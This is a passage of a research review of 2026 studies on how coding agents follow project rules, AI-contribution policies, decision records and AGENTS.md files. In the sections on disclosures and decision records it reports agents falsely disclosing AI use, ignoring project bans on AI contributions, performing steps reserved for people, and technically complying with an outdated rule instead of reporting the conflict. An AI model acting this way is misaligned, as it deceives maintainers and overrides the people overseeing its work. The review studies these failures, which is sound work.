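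When given the link, the agents violated 43.1% of the applicable rules. They must have followed most of the others out of habit or by copying the existing code, since they had rarely seen the rules. Gemini almost never retrieved any rule text but still complied slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Luna, which retrieved some in 43.2% of its runs with OpenHands.

Finding the rules does not seem to be the main difficulty. Agents opened the local file in 91.6% of runs, and nearly all of its text then reached the model, but compliance rose by only about 8.75 percentage points and roughly four fifths of the violations remained. The gain was small partly because Kimi, when run with mini-SWE-agent, opened the file in only 42.6% of runs. Without that combination, the average gain is still under ten points.

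The checkers probably understate the file's benefit. The average gain is 12.7 points on the exact checkers alone. Even then, agents with the file violated about a third of the applicable rules.

Even when an agent has the text of the rules, it has to recognise which ones apply and still act on them many steps later, when it writes the commit message. Matplotlib alone has 167 rules in the benchmark, while an average run in any project triggers about 22.

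Dang and colleagues also report a violation rate of 34.1% for solved tasks, which is lower than 43.1% almost entirely because of how they count rules that apply to a run but that the checker lacks the evidence to judge. For example, a project may require that a new test fail on the old code, and the stored record doesn't show whether it would. The 43.1% figure excludes such rules, while the 34.1% figure (7.7 violations among 22.6 applicable rules) counts them as not broken. Over all runs with the link, solved or not, counting them as not broken gives a rate of about 36%, and counting them all as broken would give about 53%.

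Another limitation is that the models were not flagships. According to the website i-SCOOP, GPT-5.6 Luna is the fast, affordable version below GPT-5.6 Terra and the flagship, Sol. The Gemini and DeepSeek models are also "Flash" versions. They solved between 78% and 94% of the bug-fixing tasks, but a flagship model might comply with more of the rules, though probably not all of them. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added one rule about a marker comment to projects' instruction files, and Claude Opus 5 followed it in 64% to 78% of sessions, depending on the wording.

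### Compliance by kind of rule

The effect of the local file varies greatly between kinds of rules. Each cell of the table gives the figure for mini-SWE-agent first and OpenHands second.

| What the rules govern | Example | Compliance with link | Compliance with local file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | Write the summary in the past tense (Django) | 59.9% / 63.4% | 87.0% / 90.1% |
| Pull requests and release metadata | Add a changelog entry (Astropy) | 36.4% / 39.6% | 51.6% / 58.9% |
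| General code quality | Pass the project's formatting checks (Django) | 41.1% / 41.5% | 56.1% / 54.4% |
| AI-assisted contributions | Disclose which AI tools you used (Django) | 15.3% / 20.6% | 26.6% / 30.7% |
| Tests | Name test files `test_*.py` or `*_test.py` (Astropy) | 67.4% / 71.0% | 71.4% / 74.6% |
| Language and framework style | Do not raise a bare `Exception` (Astropy) | 84.0% / 84.2% | 85.1% / 85.9% |
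| Specialised changes | Keep data files under about 100 kB (Astropy) | 70.9% / 72.8% | 74.2% / 69.3% |
| Documentation | Describe every public function (Astropy) | 62.7% / 62.2% | 61.1% / 62.6% |

Agents mostly followed the rules on language style without seeing them, so the file could add little. Commit rules are different because no single habit satisfies every project. Django requires an issue number in the commit message, and Flask, another web framework, prohibits one. An agent can't guess which rule a project has, but once it knows, it can easily follow the rule when it commits. Agents therefore broke commit rules mostly because they hadn't found them.

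The documentation figures are less informative than they seem, because agents trigger a documentation rule only when they write or edit documentation, which they rarely did. An agent that neglects documentation can therefore avoid these rules. More generally, doing less work can raise the compliance rate. Dang and colleagues give the example of a one-line commit that triggers six rules and passes all of them, while a complete submission triggers 24 and passes 23. For this reason, they also report how many rules each agent triggers.

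The rules on AI-assisted contributions make up 4% of the benchmark, but nearly all of them apply to nearly every task in their project. Going by the published counts, they accounted for about two fifths of the violations in runs with the link, and without them the overall violation rate would have been about a third. An agent working alone could not have avoided some of these violations, because eighteen checkers, most of them in this group, require a person's involvement, for instance to certify that someone has read and understood the change.

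Among solved tasks, 50.3% of violations, such as committing without first running the tests, appear only in the record of the agent's actions. A benchmark that checks only the final patch would miss them. But this half probably includes many missing disclosures, because Dang and colleagues group disclosure rules with those that require a record of how the agent worked to check. A maintainer could see that a pull request contains no disclosure, but not that an agent wrote the pull request.

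### Disclosures, bans and human approval

Projects' rules on AI are new and inconsistent, so agents are unlikely to guess them. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined 281 such policies and found that 48.8% require contributors to disclose AI use and 14.9% prohibit AI in code contributions. The policies differ on what to disclose and where. Some require a line such as `Assisted-by` in the commit message, and others forbid the `Co-authored-by` line that some agents add by default.

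Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied these rules separately in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*. They collected 455 rules from 102 communities and built RepoComplianceBench, which has 106 tasks from 49 projects. Each task tests one of four duties: disclosing AI use, running the required checks, declining to contribute where the project bans AI, or leaving a step to a person.

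Nobody told the agents to look for a policy, and they opened the file with the relevant rule in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%), not counting rules in files that the harness loads automatically. Yang and colleagues also ran the tasks with the exact rule quoted in AGENTS.md. In a further condition, agents that broke the rule received one message that named it and asked for a correction.

| Duty | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
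|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use | No help | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| | Rule quoted | 20% | 60% | 77% | 77% |
| | After feedback | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
| Run required checks | No help | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| | Rule quoted | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| | After feedback | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Decline where AI is banned | No help | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Rule quoted | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
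| | After feedback | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |

Each figure rests on at most 30 runs, so small differences mean little. Quoting the rule greatly increased disclosure for three of the four agents but had no clear effect on running checks. GPT-5.3-Codex almost never ran the checks even with the rule in its instruction file, but always did after feedback at the end, so it was evidently able to comply. That feedback came from a judge that had been given the rule to look for. Outside an experiment, someone first has to build a way to detect violations. ContextCov, covered in a later section, tries to automate this step.

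Some disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their pull requests as "Claude", and some agents ticked a box stating that no AI was involved. Yang and colleagues suggest that the harness should fill in the model's name, since it has that information. The harness would still have to follow each project's format, given the disagreements that Hora and colleagues found.

Bans were the least effective rules. When AGENTS.md quoted the ban, agents declined in only three of 116 runs. Yang and colleagues think agents readily extend their work but resist undoing it. That could explain why GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases after being asked to withdraw it, but not why agents went ahead after reading the ban at the start, when they had no work to undo. Those agents may have given the user's request to fix the bug more weight than the project's policy. In Xu and Wu's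 experiment, agents usually followed instruction files over existing code, but existing code, unlike a user's request, isn't an instruction.

The test is also somewhat strict, because it counts a finished patch with a pull request description as a violation even though the user could still decide not to submit it. This objection doesn't apply to the duty to leave certain steps to a person, which the agent violates by performing such a step itself. Without help, none of the four agents stopped for a person in a total of 37 runs. After feedback, only DeepSeek did, in three of nine runs.

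Yang and colleagues recommend that projects enforce bans and human approval from outside the agent, for example with a bot that closes AI-written pull requests or a review that the agent can't skip.

### Rules with an order or a priority

An agent can break a rule about order, such as running tests before a commit, even if it does everything the rule mentions. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested such rules with 358 tasks from 23 projects. The user's request includes the requirements, so the agent does not have to look them up. A language model wrote the requirements for each task. Five engineers reviewed the requirements for 50 tasks and judged 94% feasible.

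The benchmark, also called ANCHOR, links some requirements in one of three ways:

- AND means that the agent must satisfy both.
- THEN means that it must satisfy both in the given order.
- PRIORITY means that the two conflict and one matters more. The agent passes if it satisfies the more important one, whatever happens to the other. For instance, a developer may want a change of under 50 lines, but care more about keeping the public interface intact.

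In one example, a developer asks an agent to reproduce a bug by running the existing tests, then change the code and run the tests again. An agent that changes the code first might produce the same patch, but it wouldn't know whether the tests detect the bug, so passing them afterwards would be much weaker evidence that the bug is fixed.

On average, agents passed 64.0% of the PRIORITY relations, 58.1% of AND and 46.7% of THEN. AND and THEN both involve two requirements, but THEN also requires the agent to meet them in order. The order seems to add some difficulty, although the relations come from different tasks. The true pass rate for THEN may be lower, because the language model that judged the runs sometimes accepted the right actions in the wrong order.

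The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 in the Cline harness, satisfied 70.1% of the individual requirements but passed every item in only 19.0% of tasks. A task has almost ten items on average, and missing one fails the task. The task pass rate also penalizes agents that handle a conflict correctly, because an agent that sacrifices the less important requirement passes the PRIORITY relation but still fails the task.

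Agents did best on limits such as adding no new dependencies (72.4%), which they can often follow by doing nothing. They did worst on reporting their work (41.0%) and following workflow rules (50.1%). This means agents don't have trouble with prohibitions in general. The bans in RepoComplianceBench are different because obeying them means giving up the task.

A language model sorted 20,726 failures by apparent cause. It attributed 38.2% to requirements that the agent had not noticed, 21.9% to requirements that it had noticed but treated as less important than something else, and 5.2% to a lack of ability. These labels are guesses based on the requirements and the judge's explanations, since nobody can directly observe what a model noticed. Pass rates also depended on the harness, which may affect what the model notices. With the same requirements in the request, GPT-5.4-Mini passed 58.5%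 of all items in the OpenCode harness and 30.8% in Cline.

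## Decision records supplied to a coding agent

A decision record sets out how a system should work and why, whereas contribution rules mostly cover how to submit a change. In *Context-Augmented Code Generation*, Dillon and Varanasi (2026) tested whether an agent breaks fewer of a team's decisions when it can consult them. They used Brief, a tool that stores decisions and supplies them to coding agents. Both authors work for the company that sells Brief.

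The researchers built a small web application, Prism Analytics, and entered 15 decisions about it into Brief, along with invented user profiles, customer requests and notes on competitors. Claude Code attempted each of eight tasks three times with only the code and three times with Brief. Two or three of the decisions applied to each task. Following a decision earned one point for a matter of style, two for an important pattern, and three for security or compliance, up to a maximum of 41 points. A program searched the agent's changes for text that indicated whether it had followed each decision, and a reviewer checked the results.

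The agent scored 19 of 41 points (46%) with only the code and 39 (95%) with Brief. The "49%" in the paper's full title is the difference in percentage points. The score slightly more than doubled.

### The CSV export

In one task, a user asks for a button on the analytics dashboard that exports data as a CSV file, a simple text format for tables. People should be able to choose a date range and see how many records they will get. Three decisions apply:

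| Decision | Points | Followed with only the code | Followed with Brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrap every data export in `withAuditLog()` | 3 | No | Yes |
| Use `DateRangePicker`, not the older `CalendarRange` | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Give buttons that only read data the "secondary" style | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The team needs the audit log for SOC 2, a standard for auditing how companies protect customer data. Given only the code, the agent built a working export that left no entry in the log. The code contained the function `withAuditLog()`, but Dillon and Varanasi say that nothing there showed that exports should use it. The agent did choose the right date picker, which the dashboard already used, although another page still used the old one. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that agents copy the closest code.

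With Brief, the agent made ten queries before it wrote any code. One returned the decision about audit logs and its reason. Another returned the profile of an administrator who needs a record of every export for a quarterly review. Brief then produced a specification that explicitly required `withAuditLog()`. The agent therefore received the rule in three forms, only one of which was a decision record.

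The agent with Brief followed all three decisions on this task but received five of six points. Dillon and Varanasi explain that it lost one point in one of the three runs for a non-standard event name, but the average would then be about 5.7. On another task, the agent followed both decisions but received three of four points, and they don't explain why. These discrepancies are small and make Brief look slightly worse.

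The same audit rule applied to two other tasks. When a user asked for a way to delete many items at once and wanted the action logged, the agent that had only the code used another function, `createAuditEntry()`, which doesn't record the number of rows or match the compliance report's format. But when it built a page for viewing the audit log, it used `withAuditLog()` correctly for that page's export. In reporting that result, Dillon and Varanasi mention "DG-003" without explaining it. The code apparently contained some sign of the rule, which they class as partly visible.

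### Where the missing points came from

Dillon and Varanasi's results for individual decisions contradict their conclusion that the agent with only the code followed every decision the code made visible. They also conclude that it followed few of the others. The table totals the points by how visible they judged each decision to be.

| Visible in the code | Times a decision applied | Points available | Points with only the code |
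|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10 | 18 | 13 |
| Partly | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| No | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the 22 points the agent missed, only five concerned decisions that were not visible in the code at all, and another five concerned decisions that were.

Some of the losses had little to do with missing decisions. In one task, the agent had to split a long list of users into pages. It found helper functions for this in the code, wrongly concluded that the list already used them, and changed nothing. It lost five points as a result, a quarter of the gap between the two set-ups. A specification with a list of requirements might have prevented the mistake without any recorded decisions.

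Three of the five points for invisible decisions are also debatable. They come from a request for a dark mode, where Dillon and Varanasi applied a rule about environment variables (settings a program reads from its surroundings when it starts). The agent that had only the code saved the user's choice in the browser, so it needed no environment variable. SWE-SHIELD's judges might have called this patch neutral.

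The remaining two points are a clear example. The team wanted a new notification settings page to have a feature flag, a switch for turning a feature on or off without changing the code. Nothing in the code indicated this. The agent added the flag only with Brief.

The two set-ups also differed in more than access to decisions:

- The agent had five minutes per task without Brief and 30 with it. Its runs without Brief lasted 5.1 minutes on average, so many of them probably hit the limit. That may be one reason why it wrote no tests, compared with 838 when it had Brief.
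- Only the set-up with Brief had a planning step, in which the stronger model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the specification. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the code in both.
- The agent could consult Brief again while it worked. In the task about deleting items, this is how it learned the difference between the two logging functions.

Dillon and Varanasi did not test these parts separately, so nobody can tell how much the records contributed. They acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they designed the tasks to produce a gap and scored the agent on the same decisions that Brief contained. The reviewer, who did not know which changes were made with Brief, would have merged all eight of those and only two of the others. But the reviewer could have guessed, since only the changes made with Brief came with dozens of tests.

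The 95% is still well above the overall compliance rates in SWE-Gate and SWE-CC, even when agents there had the rules. Brief's specification and later reminders may have helped, but these decisions are also easy to follow once an agent knows them. Many only require using one named function instead of another, much like SWE-CC's commit rules.

### Evidence from other experiments

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) includes a small experiment that comes closest to testing the effect of a recorded decision alone. The project had two equivalent login modules, and the code did not show which one the team had approved. An agent recorded the decision in one session, and an agent in a new session had to say which module to import. Agents chose the wrong module in every trial without the record and in none with it. The result was the same for a leading model and the smaller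 Claude Haiku, with five trials per condition.

The agents without the record called the choice a tie and guessed. Random guesses would have been right about half the time, so the agents evidently shared a preference for the module the team had not approved. The test confirms that a record can supply a fact no model could work out. But the agents only had to answer a question about that fact, whereas an agent adding gift cards has to realise that a record about money applies.

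*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) tested longer design documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built a task management program, either from the functional requirements alone or from the requirements plus a description of the intended architecture. The architecture divided the program into services that could communicate only through an event bus, a shared channel where one service announces an event and others react. The three programs built without the description all worked, but none had an event bus. A grading model gave them an average of 5.08 out of 10, compared with 8.42 for the three built with the description.

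That gap is partly a result of the grading, since the grader looked for an architecture that one group of agents had not been told about. The two groups scored almost the same on an automated check (96.8% and 100%), because it mostly tested things that both had done. Canedo's result therefore means that the agent did not arrive at the team's design on its own but could mostly follow it when told about it.

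The description also didn't say how to handle a difficult case. When someone comments on a task, the program has to notify the person assigned to it, but the comment service is not allowed to query the task service to find out who that is. Some agents broke this rule without mentioning it. In the best solutions, the router, which receives all requests, looked up the person and passed the name along.

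*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites two further studies that seem to point in opposite directions. In the first, *Improving LLM-assisted code generation through the use of architectural documents* (Cervantes, Kazman and Cai, 2026), a model's code conformed much better to the design when the model was given an architecture document. Adding an explicit implementation plan made the program more correct and more modular. This is relevant to the Brief result because it suggests that documents and planning each contribute something. But it is a single case study in which people oversaw the model.

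In the second, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint Decay*, had agents build the same web service with more and more of its structure prescribed: first the framework alone, then also a layered architecture, a database, and a library for accessing the database. Among the eight more capable combinations of agent and model, the average share of checks passed fell by 30 percentage points. (Ghimire and Damian give the figure as 27.)

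This does not mean that writing decisions down does harm. The agents mostly followed the structural requirements but made mistakes implementing them, such as incorrect database queries. The drop was still 28 points when Dente and colleagues ignored violations of the requirements. Requiring PostgreSQL alone led to a 19-point drop, presumably because agents with a free choice could pick a simpler database. But in an existing project, the agent has to deal with the database whether or not a record mentions it. The study is still a good reason to measure functional success alongside compliance, since an agent may follow a decision and produce code that doesn't work.

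### Rules with and without their reasons

Ghimire and Damian cite a census of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories in which 74% of the directives for agents gave no reason. There seems to be no published experiment comparing coding agents given the same rules with and without reasons. Brief supplied rules and reasons together, and Canedo included the reasons in every version of the architecture description.

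The argument for recording reasons rests on experience. In the article *Context Anchoring*, Garg (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends a short document for each feature that lists every decision with its reason and the rejected alternative. In one of his projects, the team used the BullMQ library directly to retry failed operations and decided against adding its own `RetryQueue` module in between. The code doesn't show that the team rejected this module, so an agent in a later session could easily propose it again.

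Garg also observes that in long conversations, models lose the reasons for a decision before they lose the decision itself. A model may retain the fact that the project uses PostgreSQL but not why the team preferred it to MongoDB, which stores data as free-form documents. It may then suggest a data structure better suited to MongoDB. The observation seems plausible, but Garg did not measure the effect.

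A rule without a reason will often be enough. In the task about deleting items, Brief explained why `createAuditEntry()` was the wrong function, but "use `withAuditLog()`" would probably have worked as well. Reasons should matter more when a task falls outside the wording of the rule. If the online shop's rule is to store prices in cents, an agent might not apply it to a gift card's balance, which is not a price. If the agent also reads that every part of the program adds up amounts without converting them, it is more likely to see that the rule covers the balance.

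An incomplete reason could also mislead the agent. Suppose the only recorded reason for the shop's use of cents is to avoid errors in binary arithmetic. The agent might decide that an exact decimal type avoids those errors too, and store 25.00. The code that expects cents would then get the wrong amount.

The wording of a record may also matter. Nygard's format states a decision ("We will store every amount as a whole number of cents") without addressing the reader. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes tests outside programming in which Grok and DeepSeek models complied much less when a rule was worded as information than as a command. Other models, including Llama 4 and Qwen 3.5, complied about equally with both. A team that uses several models might therefore put a direct instruction next to the record.

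### Getting the right record to the agent

The simplest way to deliver decisions is to keep them in one easy-to-find file. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a `DECISIONS.md` file in a project's main folder. This works while the list is short. A project with many records can instead keep an index, with one line per record, and let the agent open the ones it needs. The index should be a local file, since the agents in SWE-CC seldom followed links. The titles also have to use the terms of the agent's task. An agent working on gift cards would not open a record titled "Record 7: Numeric representation".

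With retrieval, the harness or a separate tool searches the records for the agent. Brief works this way. GitLab, which runs a software development platform, describes a similar design in *Spec-Driven Development (SDD)*, where a decision log goes into the prompt that produces an implementation plan. Gupta and colleagues point out that retrieving too few earlier records leads to generic answers, while retrieving too many can distract the model. They studied models that write new records, but the same problem probably affects models that write code. *REM* (2026) tested a related kind of memory, notes from an agent's earlier runs, and found that they helped mid-level models but lowered the strongest models' scores by several points.

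A third option, proposed in *Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026), is to record decisions in commit messages. Labelled lines in each message state the constraints behind the change, the alternatives rejected and any warnings for later developers. Before an agent edits a file, it runs a command that lists the decisions from all earlier changes to that file. Unlike a separate document, the explanation stays with the change it explains. But if an agent puts gift cards in a new file, that file has no history, so the command returns nothing about cents. Stetsenko has not tested Lore, and concedes that separate records remain better for decisions that affect the whole system.

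These methods can be combined. The shop could put the rule itself in its instruction file, where the harness loads it every time, and point to the record for the rest:

> Store every amount of money as whole cents, including balances and refunds. Before you make an exception, read `docs/decisions/0007.md`.

This takes up little room in the prompt, and the agent knows the rule even if it never opens the record. It would open the record mainly when considering an exception, when the reasons matter most. No experiment has shown that this works better than the alternatives, but it avoids the most obvious weakness of each. It suits only the few decisions that apply to many tasks, since an instruction file with hundreds of such lines would have the same problem as a long list of records.

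### Records that no longer apply

Suppose the shop starts to sell screws at half a cent each, and Record 19 replaces whole cents with an exact decimal type. Nygard's method keeps Record 7 and marks it as superseded. A person who opens it sees the status at the top, but a search tool that returns only the matching paragraph might give the agent both decisions without the status that shows which one is in force. *PROJECTMEM* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by keeping a full log of decisions, letting a new decision explicitly retire an old one, and giving the agent a short summary. The system's effect on repeated mistakes has not yet been measured.

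A decision record with the wrong status is harder to deal with. *Coding agents love decision records*, a developer's blog post, describes an agent that had to build a feature for which the project's storage method was no longer suitable. The record still listed that method as mandatory. Instead of reporting the conflict, the agent added another layer of code so that the feature would technically comply. Filtering out superseded records would not have helped, because nobody had marked this one as superseded.

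The developer's remedy is a passage in AGENTS.md under which accepted records are binding, proposed ones are not, and superseded ones are only history. If a task conflicts with an accepted record, the agent must stop and discuss whether to change the task or the record. This might work, since Claude Code nearly always noticed the conflict between file and code in Xu and Wu's experiment but had no instruction to stop. However, someone must be available to answer the agent.

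The same post warns that agents allowed to edit records tend to turn every clarification into an amendment and every small detail into a rule. The developer therefore keeps only the current text in each record and relies on the project's version history for earlier text. This departs from Nygard's method but leaves fewer obsolete sentences for an agent to find.

### An experiment on records alone

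To find out what decision records contribute, an experiment would have to vary them while keeping the model, time limit and tools the same. A reasonable design would have six conditions, in which the agent gets no recorded decisions, the rules alone, or the rules with their reasons, each with and without a planning step. Comparing the conditions would separate the effects of the rules, the reasons and the planning, which Dillon and Varanasi could not do. The records would go straight into the prompt, so that failures to find them don't affect the result. A second experiment could then compare ways of delivering them.

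The tasks should come from several projects whose developers wrote their records before anyone planned the experiment. People who don't know what the agents will do should decide in advance which decisions apply to each task. The tasks should also include cases that separate a rule from its reason, as the shop's could:

- The agent adds gift cards, and the rule mentions only prices. Here the reason should help the agent to extend the rule.
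- The agent adds exchange rates between currencies. These are not amounts of money, so an agent that rounds them to whole cents has applied the rule too widely.
- The agent works on refunds after Record 19 has replaced Record 7. It should follow the newer record, or ask if the two are unclear.
- The agent changes the colour of a button. No record applies, and any loss of functional success would be a cost of the extra text.

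The experiment would need many more than eight tasks. *One Run Is Not Enough* (Renor, 2026) tested whether a small model does better when the harness reminds it of its earlier findings. On the first 48 tasks, the model solved 29 with the reminder and 25 without it. After 98 tasks, the totals were 47 and 48, so the apparent benefit had disappeared. Merely repeating a task changed the outcome about one time in five.

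A standard formula gives the approximate number of tasks needed to compare two conditions on the same tasks:

n = (1.96 √p + 0.84 √(p − d²))² / d²

Here d is the difference in success rates that the experiment should detect, and p is the share of tasks on which the two conditions give different results. The constants correspond to the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If p is 20%, as Renor's repeated runs suggest, and d is ten percentage points, the experiment needs about 155 tasks. It would need more if many tasks came from the same project, because their results would not be independent.

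Running 155 tasks three times under each of six conditions makes 2,790 runs. At the 52 to 66 cents per task that Dillon and Varanasi report, the runs would cost less than 2,000 dollars. Most of the expense would be the labor of choosing the tasks and judging the results.

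## Instruction files and success at coding tasks

A team that puts a decision in its instruction file knows the agent will at least receive it. Many developers also expect an agent to solve more tasks if the file describes the project well. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* with four combinations of agent and model.

The usual benchmarks draw on projects without instruction files, so Gloaguen and colleagues built CTXBench, a set of 138 tasks from past changes to 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers provided them. Each agent attempted each task once without a file, once with the developers' file, and once with a file generated by its own model. The agents also attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, but only with no file or a generated one. The table shows the results on CTXBench.

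| Model | Success: no file | Generated file | Developers' file | Dollars per task: no file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% | 1.15 | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

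Instruction files written by developers raised success by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 4% in relative terms, but the increase is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). If the files had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in five. Generated files lowered success by about two points on CTXBench and half a point on SWE-bench Lite, neither of which is significant. Developers' files did better than generated ones by about four points. That difference is significant on its own (p = 0.038) but would not be significant after correcting for the four comparisons made.

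These results are consistent with a modest benefit. A p-value of 0.21 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to +6 points. Detecting a true gain of 2.4 points would take about 2,700 pairs of runs, by the sample-size formula given earlier and assuming that 20% of pairs have different outcomes, but there were 552 pairs across the four agents. Most of the average gain came from Qwen, the weakest model, while the other three gained half a point on average.

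The increase in cost is much more certain. Developers' files raised it by an average of 19% across the four agents, and generated files raised it by 23% (20% on SWE-bench Lite). All three increases are significant. Gloaguen and colleagues describe the 19% as a maximum, but GPT-5.2's cost rose by 42%.

The agents responded to the files. With a file, they ran more tests and searched and read more code. They used a project's own tools 2.5 times per task when the file named them and less than 0.05 times when it didn't. Part of that gap may arise because not all projects have such tools, but agents also used them more with a file than without one. With files written by developers, GPT-5.2 produced 20% more reasoning tokens, which make up the text a model writes to work through a problem.

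Nearly all the files that three of the models generated contained an overview of the codebase, as did eight of the 12 files that developers wrote. Agents with an instruction file needed about as many steps as agents without one to reach the first file that the real change had modified, although an overview should help them find the right code. GPT-5.1 mini needed more steps with an instruction file, partly because it searched for the file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, even though the harness had already put it in the prompt.

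The overviews probably repeated what agents could find elsewhere. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed all other documentation from the projects, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average for the three models they tested. Generated files also did better there than the ones developers wrote.

### Two agents and three ways to supply the text

Prakhar Khatri tested newer models in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* and varied how they received guidance. The tasks were 17 past changes to three Python projects. Agents received either no guidance, the whole AGENTS.md in the prompt, or topic pages they could open when needed. For two of the projects, these pages contained far more text than AGENTS.md. Each agent attempted each task three times per condition, for 288 runs in total.

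| Agent and model | No guidance | AGENTS.md in the prompt | Topic pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (15 tasks) | 24 of 45 (53.3%) | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 25 of 45 (55.6%) |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 (17 tasks) | 30 of 51 (58.8%) | 29 of 51 (56.9%) | 27 of 51 (52.9%) |

None of the differences is significant. Khatri also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out differences of 10 points or more for Claude Code and 15 points or more for Codex.

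These bounds are weaker evidence than they appear, because most tasks were so easy or so hard that an agent got the same result in every condition, and such tasks can't reveal an effect of the file. Khatri calculates that an experiment with 17 tasks would have a 43% chance of missing a true effect of 30 points, and that detecting an effect of 10 points would take 120 to 200 tasks. On the four tasks that Codex solved only some of the time, it did better without guidance (58%) than with either kind (42%), but four tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion.

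Khatri also examined near misses, including the incorrectly implemented check mentioned earlier. In another, a library for Google's Firebase service had to renew an authentication token before it expired. The agent's code instead waited for a request to fail and then tried again. It passed 109 tests and failed one. Khatri reran both tasks in all conditions, and AGENTS.md never turned a failure into a success. On the Firebase task, Claude Code succeeded in two of three runs without guidance, one with AGENTS.md and none with the topic pages.

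Khatri's explanation, a lack of skill, fits the incorrect check better than the token problem, because whether to renew a token in advance or retry after a failure is a design decision that a team could write down. The existing instruction file did not help in the experiment, but Khatri leaves open whether one written for the task would.

### Why the cost results conflict

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found that instruction files make agents more efficient. They had Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, recreate 124 past changes from 10 projects with and without each project's AGENTS.md. With the file, median runtime fell by 28.6%, from 99 to 70 seconds, and median output tokens fell by 16.6%, from 2,925 to 2,440. Both differences are significant.

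The results conflict partly because the studies used different measures. Gloaguen and colleagues measured the cost in dollars, which includes everything the model reads. In the experiment by Lulla and colleagues, the median number of input tokens was about 40 times the median number of output tokens and rose by 3.4% with the file, which was not a significant change. The faster runs were therefore not necessarily cheaper. Lulla and colleagues also did not test whether the code worked. They inspected 50 results to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt, but an agent can make a real attempt and still finish sooner by skipping a useful test.

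The measures cannot fully explain the difference in results, though, since GPT-5.2 reasoned more with developers' files in one experiment and a closely related model wrote less in the other. The tasks and files also differed. Lulla and colleagues chose changes of at most 100 lines, while the average in CTXBench was 119 and the largest was nearly 2,000. They also selected files that described the project, its structure and its conventions. They suspect such a file saves the agent some exploration, although Gloaguen and colleagues found no sign of this in their tasks.

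What a file tells the agent to do probably matters more. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the instructions about testing from generated files, GPT-5.2's cost fell by 21% on CTXBench and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success. But an instruction about tests can also save time. In Khatri's experiment, the AGENTS.md for the Opshin compiler warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt, compared with 3.7 without guidance, and finished 23% sooner, though on only five tasks. Codex showed no such effect, and Claude Code was slower with guidance on the Firebase project, where the tests are fast.

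Khatri attributes the conflicting results mainly to instruction files making the prompt longer. This seems unlikely, because a longer prompt does not explain why Codex wrote less, and Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear relation between a file's length and the cost.

### Better compliance with the same test results

An instruction file can improve a design without changing the success rate. In the gift-card example, the agent's tests pass whether it stores 25.00 or 2500, so a benchmark that relied on those tests would show no benefit from an instruction to store amounts in cents.

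CTXBench would miss many such improvements. Most of the past changes came without suitable tests, so a model was told to write new ones that accept any solution that does what the task requires and don't depend on internal details. Gloaguen and colleagues then loosened the tests for 25 tasks by hand. One test for Opshin had required a particular error message, and after the edit it required only that the command fail. This is a sensible way to test whether code works, but a convention about error messages or helper functions can hardly affect the score.

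The task descriptions also left less for an instruction file to add, because a model had rewritten them to include the expected behaviour and, for new features, an exact specification. When Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote the SWE-bench Lite descriptions in the same way, success rose by about 15 points for the two models they tested, far more than with any instruction file.

Experiments that measure both compliance and test results suggest that one can change without the other. RepoNorm's written norms clearly raised compliance, but the gains in functional success were not significant. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to begin every function with the comment `// @tracked`. The agent wrote the comment in about two thirds of functions when given this instruction, and never wrote it otherwise. After accounting for differences between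 tasks, McMillan found no detectable relation between following the rule and passing tests.

Gloaguen and colleagues tracked which tools the agents used but did not check whether the agents' code followed the conventions in the files. The files may therefore have improved compliance even though test scores stayed flat, but the results don't show whether they did.

### Prohibitions, long files and long sessions

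In *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied which rules help Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, solve tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They chose 58 tasks that the agent solved only some of the time. It solved 50.0% of them without rules and 56.9% to 63.8% with rules, depending on which of seven sets it was given. Rules drawn at random from other projects worked as well as carefully chosen ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of rules makes the model work more carefully.

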